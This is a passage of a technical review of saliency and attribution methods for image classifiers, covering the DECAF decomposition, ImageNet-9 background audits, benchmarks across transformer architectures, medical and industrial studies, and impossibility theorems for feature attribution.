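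Both results show that the calculation works as intended on trained networks, but they are weaker evidence about half-revealed photographs. In the test of C, each step raised the chance that the wall colour would switch, so every image was an ordinary complete scene. A swapped label and an opposed response are also nearly the same observation, the first recorded as an answer and the second as a score.

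For F, You trained 18 networks to recognise shape while ignoring floor colour in finished scenes. Some also learned to react to floor colour in partly revealed scenes, and others learned not to. F closely followed how often changing the floor colour altered the networks' predictions on partly revealed scenes, which here too is nearly what F itself measures.

A test of 135 classifiers of five types on tabular data about forest land gave similar results. E correlated at 0.864 with how often an effect persisted in a new context, C at 0.987 with how often it reversed, and F at 0.974 with hidden changes in prediction. Simpler summaries of the same responses did about as well. The signed average correlated at 0.878 with persistence, slightly better than E, and a plain measure of opposed response correlated at 0.974 with reversals and 0.965 with hidden changes. Much of the information therefore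 seems to come from recording the responses, regardless of how they are sorted afterwards.

The forest data also show that classifiers may not learn what planted features are meant to teach them. One set of training data was meant to teach the classifiers to reverse an effect. Random forests reversed it in 82 per cent of cases and small neural networks in 74 per cent, but the other three types almost always dropped the effect. You therefore compared the scores with each model's measured predictions instead of with what the training data were supposed to teach.

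### The audit of 72 networks

The ImageNet-9 audit covers 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and 48 networks that You trained further on ImageNet-9. The 48 networks cover every combination of six architectures, two random seeds and four kinds of training images: the originals, objects on random backgrounds, objects on backgrounds from the next class, and objects alone. Their dependence on backgrounds should therefore vary widely.

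Each pair consists of a Mixed-Same picture and a version of it with a background from a random class or from the next class. The score is the probability of the correct broad class. The common starting point is a blurred average of the two pictures,

$$x_0 = \mathrm{Blur}\Big(\frac{x^+ + x^-}{2}\Big)$$

and each picture fades in from it over nine steps, which takes 18 runs of the network per pair. The threshold is 0.02.

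To check the three numbers, You defined three behaviours from the networks' predictions:

- **Reliance:** the network is right with a same-class background, but a random-class one changes its answer or lowers the probability of the right class by at least 0.20.
- **Reversal:** a background from the next class makes the network switch from the object's class to the background's.
- **Hidden sensitivity:** the final difference is below 0.02, but blurring, adding noise to, pixelating, recolouring or shuffling the background changes the answer or moves the probability by at least 0.20.

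The paper reports how often a case with the behaviour scores higher than a case without it, where guessing would give 0.5. For reliance, E reached 0.930 and Abs 0.900, but the size of the final difference alone reached 0.960. This is expected, because the behaviour is itself a change in the finished pictures. Testing whether a network relies on a background therefore requires only the two finished pictures, and following the steps in between makes the estimate slightly worse.

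For hidden sensitivity, F reached 0.878, Abs 0.433, and the final difference 0.316. These figures don't fit the paper's description of the comparison as including only pairs with a negligible final difference. For such pairs, the rule assigns the whole response to F, so F equals Abs and the two must rank the pairs identically.

One possible explanation is that the calculation used all pairs and counted those with a larger final difference as lacking the behaviour. F is zero for these pairs by definition, so it would rank them correctly. If they made up 60 per cent of the cases without the behaviour, and F scored only 0.70 on the rest, its overall score would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.88. The low score of the final difference also fits this explanation, since every case with the behaviour has a tiny final difference. Given that low score, these pairs can make up at most about 68 per cent of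 the cases without the behaviour. F would then score at least 0.61 on the negligible pairs alone, which is better than guessing but much less impressive than 0.878.

### What 96.4 per cent agreement measures

The paper's headline result comes from 8,289 comparisons of cases that show different behaviours but have Abs values within 5 per cent of each other. A case counts as correct if the largest of E, C and F corresponds to a behaviour the network showed. DECAF was right in 96.4 per cent of cases and Abs in 35.0 per cent. These figures come from 32 of the networks and 768 objects, although the abstract presents them as a result of the 72-model audit.

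Abs is a single number, so it cannot distinguish between the three behaviours. The scoring treats it as a three-way tie and gives it a third of a point for each behaviour present. Its score of 35.0 per cent therefore reflects only the average number of behaviours per case, which was 0.350 × 3 = 1.05.

The 96.4 per cent is hard to interpret for a different reason. The behaviours are defined without using E, C or F, but the final difference determines the choice between E and F in both the label and the score. A case can show hidden sensitivity only if its final difference is below 0.02, and the rule then assigns the whole response to F. A case in which the probability falls by 0.20 has a final difference of 0.20, so its F must be zero. A fairer baseline than Abs would be a rule that outputs "F" when the final difference is below 0.02 and "E" otherwise, which needs no half-revealed pictures.

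C also doesn't fit well with the behaviour it is supposed to detect, which is reversal. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 on a same-class background and 0.2 on a bird's background, where it answers "bird". If the difference grows steadily through 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, every response agrees with the final one. E is then 0.375 and C is zero, yet the audit labels this switch a reversal. For natural images, the paper gives separate results for E and F but not for C.

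Two other results from the same data are more modest. Among cases within narrow bands of Abs, the average score over the three behaviours was 0.517 with Abs and 0.677 with DECAF. In another test, a simple model was trained to predict the behaviours, then tested on a family of architectures that was not in its training data. It scored 0.862 with E, C, F and the size of the final difference, and 0.867 with ordinary statistics such as the signed average and the number of sign changes.

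This second test also included saliency maps, by adding up the scores that six methods, among them Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and RISE, gave to the region where the two pictures differ. These totals reached 0.737 on their own and 0.918 together with the DECAF numbers. So the maps contain some information about how a network uses backgrounds, including some that the responses lack. But querying the network on swapped pictures predicted its behaviour better than the maps did. The maps were at a disadvantage because the behaviours depend on how the network reacts to other backgrounds, which a map of one picture does not show.

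### Another route between the same pictures

The most useful part of the audit changes how the pictures appear but leaves the finished pictures the same. They appear patch by patch on an 8 by 8 grid, starting where the two pictures differ most, instead of fading in everywhere at once. The table shows how much each quantity grew and how closely the rankings of the networks by that quantity matched between the two routes.

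| Quantity | Growth with patches | Agreement of rankings, random-class backgrounds | Agreement of rankings, next-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abs | about 1.8 times | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| E | almost none | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| C | about 1.8 times | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| F | more than 4 times | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An auditor who ranked the networks by how strongly they react to backgrounds on average would get nearly unrelated rankings from the two routes. This is a problem for any method that averages a network's reactions to altered images. With DECAF, the auditor can see that most of the extra response is F. Ranking by E is much steadier. The final difference doesn't depend on the route, so ranking by it would give a correlation of exactly 1.

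You tested whether the order of the patches affects the result by trying two orders, and the results agreed almost perfectly. But the two orders differ only in how they break ties, and ties are probably common only among patches that look the same in both pictures, such as those inside the object. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that a very different order would give the same result.

The threshold matters as well. In the first worked example, suppose the last response is 0.051 instead of 0.4. E is then 0.113 and C is 0.05. If it is 0.049, both drop to zero and F becomes 0.162, though the model has behaved almost identically. Averages over many pictures are less sensitive. If no picture's average response exceeds $B$, moving the threshold from $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_2$ changes E, C or F by at most

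$$B \cdot \Pr(\varepsilon_1 \le |d| < \varepsilon_2)$$

so the choice hardly matters when few final differences lie between the two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, You found that some of the response moved between F and the other two categories, but patches still raised the total without raising E.

A threshold on probabilities can also miss large losses of evidence when a network is confident. A fall from 0.99 to 0.975 is below the 0.02 threshold, but it cuts the odds of the right class from 99 to 1 down to 39 to 1. A fall of the same size from 0.5 barely changes the odds. The best networks classify over 95 per cent of ImageNet-9 pictures correctly, so many of their probabilities are presumably near 1, where a swap can remove a lot of evidence and still count as having no effect.

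The model doesn't determine the threshold, the route or the pair of pictures, so the tester has to choose them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such choices are part of the test's definition of faithfulness, and that the tester has to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. Someone who cares about finished photographs has a good reason to use the final difference, but there is no equally natural reason to prefer fading to patches.

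### Unused, or just not needed?

A high F does not show that a network's response to the background is irrelevant to how it classifies real photographs. Suppose a network can recognise a dog either by its shape or by the lawn around it. In a sharp photograph the shape is enough, so replacing the lawn with a reef changes nothing. In a blurred one the shape is unclear, so the network's answer depends on the lawn. The responses are large at first, when the image is blurred, and vanish by the end, when it is sharp. They therefore all go to F, even though the network has learned to use lawns and would do so on an out-of-focus photograph.

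The test of hidden sensitivity supports the same conclusion. It counts a case as positive when some other change to the background alters the network's answer or confidence. If reliance means how much predictions change when a feature is altered, the networks in the positive cases do rely on the background, and the swap failed to reveal it. A developer who finds a high F should therefore test the network on more kinds of background before dismissing the response.

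But F can also come from images that are unfamiliar to the network. Midway through the fade, each picture contains a faint trace of the other's background, which no ordinary photograph does. You states that F can't distinguish these artefacts from other causes, such as a network that is close to undecided. Training the networks on partly revealed pictures first, much as Hesse and colleagues did with missing patches, might help separate these causes. The audit also has no equivalent of Li's check for the effect of pasting alone. Flaws in the cut-outs should largely cancel in the final difference, as in the background gap, but may not cancel in every half-revealed picture.

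### From whole backgrounds to parts of a bird

In the audit, DECAF produces three numbers for a whole background, not a map. To rank the parts of a picture, the experimenter has to reveal the picture with and without each part in turn and use the part's E as its score. With nine steps, 16 patches take 9 × 17 = 153 runs of the network. Scoring every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture would take about 450,000 runs. So the method is practical for a few parts that someone has already outlined, but it can't check the fine detail of a saliency map.

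You tested these part scores on FunnyBirds in two ways. The native test uses the benchmark's own single deletion, which redraws the bird without the part. The held-out test measures importance with two replacements not used to compute the scores. One fills the part's area from its surroundings, and the other covers it with background texture. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured importance of the parts.

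| Network | Final difference, held-out | DECAF, held-out | Final difference, native | DECAF, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.388 | 0.451 | 0.757 | 0.616 |
| VGG-16 | 0.306 | 0.293 | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.277 | 0.475 | 0.983 | 0.850 |

In the native test, the size of the final difference scores highest on every network, as expected, because the test measures that same removal. In the held-out test, DECAF averages 0.406, against 0.324 for the final difference, 0.302 for RISE and 0.271 for Integrated Gradients. The paper concludes that the intermediate steps help when a ranking has to carry over to another way of removing a part. The evidence is thin, since most of the average gain comes from the transformer, ViT-B/16, and DECAF does slightly worse than the final difference on VGG-16.

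The drop from the native to the held-out columns is larger than any gain from DECAF. On VGG-16, a ranking that is perfect for one kind of removal has a correlation of only 0.306 with the effects of the others. *FlyHack* (2026) found a similar dependence in a model of a fly's visual system, where the task was to find important connections rather than pixels. Integrated Gradients had an agreement of 0.122 with the measured effects when the two used different replacement values and 0.565 when they used the same one.

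On ImageNet, You used the test by Hesse and colleagues, which deletes one of 16 patches at a time. Nine-step DECAF scored 0.379, ahead of the final difference at 0.371 and DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, at 0.341. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, scored 0.447, but the paper lists it separately because it queries the same deletions that define the right answer. The same objection applies to DECAF, because its last step is that deletion. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that when a test works much like the method it evaluates, it mainly measures their similarity.

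The ImageNet scores are also low because DECAF and the version of the final difference in the comparison both drop the sign, which has little to do with the steps. Without the sign, a patch whose removal raises the logit can rank as highly important. You verified that the final differences match the test's measured effects exactly, so ranking patches by the signed final difference would score a perfect 1. The effect is largest on ViT-B/16, where five-step DECAF scored 0.089 on the full set of 50,000 images, while a version of Integrated Gradients that keeps the signs scored 0.137.

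DECAF has a practical advantage because it needs only the model's scores, not access to its internals. How much faster it is than Integrated Gradients depends on how many steps Integrated Gradients uses. On DINOv2, a transformer with about a billion weights, five-step DECAF scored 0.215. Integrated Gradients scored 0.213 with 32 steps and took 4.75 times as long as DECAF. With 16 steps, it scored 0.222 and took only 2.4 times as long.

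### Who else has tested it

You designed the method, chose the behaviours and ran all of these experiments. The reruns of RISE on FunnyBirds and of Integrated Gradients on ImageNet came within 0.005 of the published scores. This is evidence that the rival methods ran correctly, but it doesn't test whether the paper's interpretation of E, C and F is correct. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

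The closest related work follows a background's influence through the layers of a network instead of through half-revealed pictures. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare a picture with a twin that lacks some cue, such as its original background, and discard pairs in which the cue adds too little to the logit of the predicted class. DECAF would assign many of the discarded pairs to F. At each layer $l$, they replace the network's internal values at the cue's position with those from the twin, and compute how much of the cue's effect disappears:

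$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Here $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ are the logits for the picture and its twin, and $z_l$ is the logit after the replacement. If removing a background lowers the logit from 8 to 5, and replacing the background's values at a middle layer lowers it to 6, then $W_l$ is 2/3. $W_l$ fell in deeper layers because the background's influence had spread beyond the place where it entered. Wang and Lu worked mainly with two other image collections with misleading backgrounds and used ImageNet-9 as a further test. Their method avoids half-revealed pictures, but it covers only cues that matter in the finished picture, so it can't show what an endpoint-null response means.

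## Do results from one network or dataset carry over to others?

Most classic tests used convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but many current classifiers are transformers. Results can differ even between two convolutional networks. On FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM ranked the bird parts much better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a wider comparison of 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, some of them partly convolutional. They used the same ImageNet pictures throughout and measured faithfulness, localisation, stability, how concentrated each map was and how long it took to compute.

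### Which rankings change

The pointing game measures localisation as the share of pictures in which a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM tied for first place with 0.98. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, it came last with 0.55, below the 0.61 scored by random points. Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on the transformer ViT-B/16, the lowest score on that network. The mean rank correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, and for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

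Nearly all the disagreement between those two networks comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The published scores of the other nine methods have a rank correlation of 0.87. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, leaving out the same two methods raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.65. So on this measure, ResNet-50 results for gradient and masking methods carry over to these two transformers better than results for Grad-CAM do.

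Nishankar and colleagues trace Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the network's final grid, where activity varies much less from cell to cell than in the transformer Swin. They argue that linear attention lets every cell take in information from the whole picture. But Karjauv found such strong mixing in Swin and MaxViT too, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box every time on both. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of architecture and size.

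### Boxes and outlines

The boxes were easy for a map to hit because they covered 59 per cent of the picture on average, while the objects' exact outlines covered only 18 per cent. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the outline.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, peak in box | VarGrad, share in outline |
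|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Chance level | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

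Grad-CAM's perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, and VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that scoring with the box badly overstates success. However, the second score replaces the box with the outline and also uses the whole map instead of the peak, so the box may not explain the entire drop. A share of 0.51 is also well above chance. Based on these averages, object pixels scored about 4.7 times as high as background pixels on Swin-B, but only 1.7 times as high on EfficientViT-B2.

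### Stable maps with little to show

Attention rollout had the most stable maps on ViT-B/16, the only one of the eight networks it works on. Its max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map after a small change to the image, was 0.090, compared with 0.186 for RISE, the next best. But it scored only 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above the score for random points. Its maps are nearly flat, so their stability is weak evidence of quality, as it would be for a constant map.

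Grad-CAM++ had a max-sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues blame its weights, which have the form

$$\frac{a}{2a + b}$$

where $a$ is a second derivative of the logit and $b$ is a sum involving third derivatives. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1.9$, the weight is 10. If $b$ moves to −2.1, the weight is −10. They argue that attention across the whole picture makes such near-zero denominators more likely. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image reached 523, so a few pictures account for most of the average.

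The same rerun gave ordinary Grad-CAM a mean of 0.27 on ViT-B/16, compared with 1.94 in the main experiment. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. A stability result may therefore not carry over even when the network and the method have the same names.

### A faithfulness score close to zero everywhere

Localisation scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a network may rely on something other than the object. The benchmark's main measure of faithfulness was faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of groups of pixels with how much the network's output drops when those groups are removed. This measure hardly distinguished the methods. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten networks. Across 118 pairs of network and method, the average correlation stayed between −0.072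 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23.

They attribute this to the networks being robust to masking. Removing an important region barely changes the logit, so the scores have little to correlate with, and a good map does no better than a bad one.

A simpler explanation may be that the test removes too few pixels at a time to affect any network much. In the August benchmark, which found the same range of averages, each image had only 20 groups of 224 scattered pixels, and each group covered less than half a per cent of the picture. If the scores and the drops were unrelated, a correlation over 20 groups would vary by about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, which matches the reported variation. ResNet-50's averages were also close to zero, although Jain and colleagues found that blacked-out squares easily disrupt the predictions of this type of network. Testing larger groups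 would help decide between the two explanations, but neither paper did so.

*HiLRP* does not provide independent confirmation either, because it shares a lead author and most of its pointing-game scores with the August paper. The two papers also report different numbers of images, 1,000 for every measure in the August paper and 100 for the full grid in *HiLRP*. With 100 images, a score of 0.92 would have a margin of error of about 0.05. Eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, so much of their order could be due to chance.

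*HiLRP* also compares the maps with Shapley values that it estimates by sampling over larger segments of the image. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these values was 0.515 on a small Swin and 0.449 on PVT-v2, but 0.077 on EfficientViT-B2. This is better evidence that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, because Shapley values depend on the network's output and not on where the object is. The paper's own method, a form of relevance propagation for many kinds of transformer, reached 0.417 on EfficientViT-B2. The comparison used only 50 images, but the gap is much larger than the margin of error of about 0.06.

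### Larger networks

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether saliency maps locate objects better on larger networks. It covered 11 networks from three families, five saliency methods, and three datasets with outlines of the relevant region. Of 90 comparisons among networks of the same family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network did best in 11 of the other 42, or 26 per cent. Each family had two to four sizes, so the largest would come first by chance in a quarter to a half of cases.

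One of Cedro and Chlebus's datasets contains chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. The networks classified these fairly well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of up to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. But when Cedro and Chlebus took as many top pixels from a map as the doctors' outline contained, at most 3.3 per cent of them fell inside the outline. They suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the outlined regions, though they also note that the regions are small.

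The best saliency maps scored lower on X-rays than on photographs of cats and dogs, but they did better relative to chance. The outlines cover 1.4 per cent of an X-ray on average, so a random map would score about 0.014, and the best score of 0.033 is 2.4 times that. On the photographs, the outlines cover 29.7 per cent and the best score was 0.458, only 1.5 times chance.

### From silicon wafers to photographs

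*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested saliency maps on networks that look for manufacturing defects. Its first dataset contains small diagrams showing which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. Attention rollout on a small vision transformer scored 0.211 on the deletion test, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other networks, including a Swin. With RISE, all four networks scored between 0.091 and 0.130, so the gap came mainly from the maps rather than the networks.

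Jia and colleagues suggest that a map is more faithful when it uses the network's own mechanism for passing information along, as rollout does with attention. But the maps also differed in resolution. Rollout gave scores to 256 patches, while Grad-CAM on the Swin had a grid of only 2 by 2 cells, too coarse to pick out a small defect. The ranking also changed when the researchers blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero. Grad-CAM on a ResNet then came first with 0.559, and rollout scored 0.693.

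On a second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four (0.770), although its maps overlapped most with the actual defects. RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938, worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. Along with the dataset, this part of the study changed the task to deciding whether an object was defective, and it used pretrained networks and a single training run. Removed patches may look like damage, which would keep the probability of "defective" high whichever pixels the map ranked first.

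### Maps of cancers in dense breasts

A method can also work better for some patients than for others. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can hide tumours. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The study used 1,345 mammograms showing cancer, three convolutional networks and three methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Unlike the breast MRI study, it could compare the maps with radiologists' outlines of the lesions.

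Grad-CAM's peak fell on or within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 44 per cent of dense breasts and 58 per cent of the others. A random point would have landed that close slightly more often in the dense breasts, so a difference in chance hit rates can't explain the gap.

The study's other score corrects for chance directly. Let $E$ be the share of the map's positive score that falls on the lesion, $|M|$ the lesion's area and $|R|$ the area of the rest of the breast. The energy lift compares the average score per pixel in the two areas:

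$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|R|}$$

A uniform map scores 0 bits, whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the average pixel value inside the lesion to the average outside it. If a lesion covers 2 per cent of the breast and receives 10 per cent of the map's total value, the ratio is 5.4, which is 2.4 bits. Jaheen mixes 1 per cent of a uniform map into every map so that the score stays finite when the lesion receives nothing.

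The table shows the score in dense breasts minus the score in non-dense breasts, before and after adjusting for case mix (differences in lesions and images between the two groups).

| Map | Gap before adjustment (bits) | Gap after adjustment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The most important difference between dense breasts and the others was the type of lesion. Clusters of tiny calcium specks made up 58.7 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8 per cent in the others, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. This difference in lesion types would produce a gap of about half a bit even if density had no effect of its own.

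But the adjustment may remove too much. If dense tissue hides lumps more easily than it hides calcium specks, density partly causes the difference in lesion types. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, image angle and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was still 0.51 bits.

Occlusion's remaining gap came mostly from EfficientNet, where it was 1.19 bits, compared with 0.07 on ResNet-50. When each method had its own adjustment for case mix, all three gaps were about 0.2 bits and none was significant. Retraining the networks with different random seeds changed Grad-CAM's adjusted gap about as much as switching architecture did. An audit of one trained network may therefore not apply even to another network with the same architecture.

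### Separating the image, the network and the map

Jaheen used three controls to find out where the unadjusted gaps came from. The first was a map made without a classifier. It subtracts a strongly blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one and keeps the positive values, which marks small bright spots. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there stand out less in the image itself. All three methods had larger gaps, but after correction for multiple tests only occlusion's was significantly larger.

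The second control replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. The gap disappeared for Grad-CAM and for Integrated Gradients, though Jaheen tested Integrated Gradients only on ResNet-50. The gap in these maps therefore depends on what the networks learned.

The third measured reliance on the lesion without using a map. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the network's score for cancer fell. Because any such edit does some damage, Jaheen then subtracted the average fall after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. By this measure, the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment for case mix, although the interval for the adjusted difference only just excluded zero.

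This affects how to read the 44 per cent. If a network relies less on the lesion, a faithful map should mark the lesion less, so some of Grad-CAM's misses may accurately reflect what the network did. An audit that compared the maps only with the radiologists' outlines would have counted all of them as errors in the maps. The results come from digitised film. Radiologists had found every cancer in the data, so the results don't show how the maps behave when dense tissue hides a cancer completely.

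## Can a user find a model's faults from its maps?

A developer who searches saliency maps for a fault usually doesn't know what the fault is. The network may rely on a hospital's tag, a blurred background or nothing improper. Theorists have examined whether the maps' scores contain enough information to distinguish these cases, and experimenters have tested whether people can use that information.

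### Two models with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property already described for Integrated Gradients, except that a method may also measure the change in output from the average output over several replacement inputs. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of single input features, it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

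A user who takes a positive Integrated Gradients score to mean that more of the input raises the output can be wrong. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so Integrated Gradients, measured from 0 to 1, gives the input a score of 1 in both. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 but lowers $g$ to 0.88.

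Two models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. For example, the function that equals $x$ for $x \ge 0.5$ and $5 - 9x$ for $x < 0.5$ matches $f$ around $x = 1$, but its score is $1 - 5 = -4$.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, within some distance of an input's present value. The user may apply any rule, as long as it uses only the scores. Let Spec be the probability of recognising the first behaviour and Sens the probability of recognising the second, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

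$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$$

and a coin flip already reaches 1. To prove it, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score there is a model with the first behaviour and that score, and another with the second behaviour and the same score. A rule that answers "falling" with probability $p$ for one must do so for the other, so it is right with probabilities $1 - p$ and $p$.

The proof works only if some of the replacement inputs lie outside the neighbourhood and the class of models can combine any chosen behaviour inside it with two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of modest size can do this.

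### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so a rule that worked for nearly every trained network would still count as a failure. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages, for curves $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs 25 to 50 per cent of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the replacement values $X$ is between 0.5 and 1.

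That condition is not enough. Take $n = 2$ and replacement values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The signs then disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 per cent of the time. But a single replacement value of 0.85 also meets the condition, and the signs then disagree only when $a$ is between 0.50 and 0.54, about 1 per cent of the time. The result seems to hold only if the replacement values average zero or meet some similar condition. When the replacement is close to the input, the scores can be quite informative about nearby behaviour.

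The theorem does not apply to some models and methods. In a linear model, the Integrated Gradients score is the weight times the distance from the replacement value, so a user can recover the weight exactly. Gradient maps are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these maps show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. In the ripple function used earlier to explain fragile maps, "small enough" meant about a thousandth. Grad-CAM and RISE are not complete either, so the theorem does not establish whether they are reliable.

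Bilodeau and colleagues also tested five methods, including the gradient, on networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All five did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. But these tests concerned single pixels, each changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. Few users care about one pixel, and the experiment doesn't show whether a map can reveal a whole watermark.

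Running the model on altered inputs avoids the theorem. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether it changes by $\varepsilon$ or more when an input moves by up to $\delta$. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, trying $n$ random values detects such a change with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one try succeeds 40 per cent of the time and five tries 92 per cent. (If the change peaks at the very edge of the range, the chance per try is only half as large.) The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent. A user who already suspects the watermark can simply erase it and compare two outputs,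 much as ImageNet-9 does with backgrounds.

Other theorems concern features that carry the same information, like the two equal inputs in the discussion of retraining. Models that fit the data equally well can rely on such features to different degrees, so no single ranking is right for all of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives its theorem from this kind of ambiguity and includes a computer-checked proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can avoid the failure. The paper describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as being about models with many linear pieces, although their proof needs only two pieces outside the neighbourhood.

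### Faults that the user doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added three artefacts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each artefact appeared with only one class. They called a network faulty if adding the artefact to other images switched more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and sound if no artefact switched more than 10 per cent.

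They then compared maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. The table shows the results for networks that estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray.

| Maps compared | Artefact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and a map of the artefact alone | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
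| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound networks, images without the artefact | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks, images with the artefact | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The first two rows cover tests of whether a map marks an artefact present in the image. The maps marked the tag fairly well and the blur hardly at all, and Adebayo and colleagues found this in both the knee and the dog images. A blurred background has no outline for a map to trace, and a viewer who saw it highlighted might not realise that the model was responding to the blur rather than the scenery.

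The last two rows concern false alarms. When the tag was in the picture, the sound network's maps looked moderately like the faulty network's. They also resembled a map of the tag alone, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For gradient maps of dogs, that resemblance was higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A user therefore can't tell from a highlighted tag which network they have. Clark and colleagues later found something similar for watermarks. Some of these maps may still be accurate, since a tag can affect a sound network's logits without changing its answer.

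The middle rows represent a user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably warn such a user. The figures support this best for guided backpropagation, whose maps were much the same for both networks. For the other three methods the similarity was weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But the published tables don't compare two sound networks, so the difference may just reflect separate training runs. In practice, a user also has no sound version of the network to compare with.

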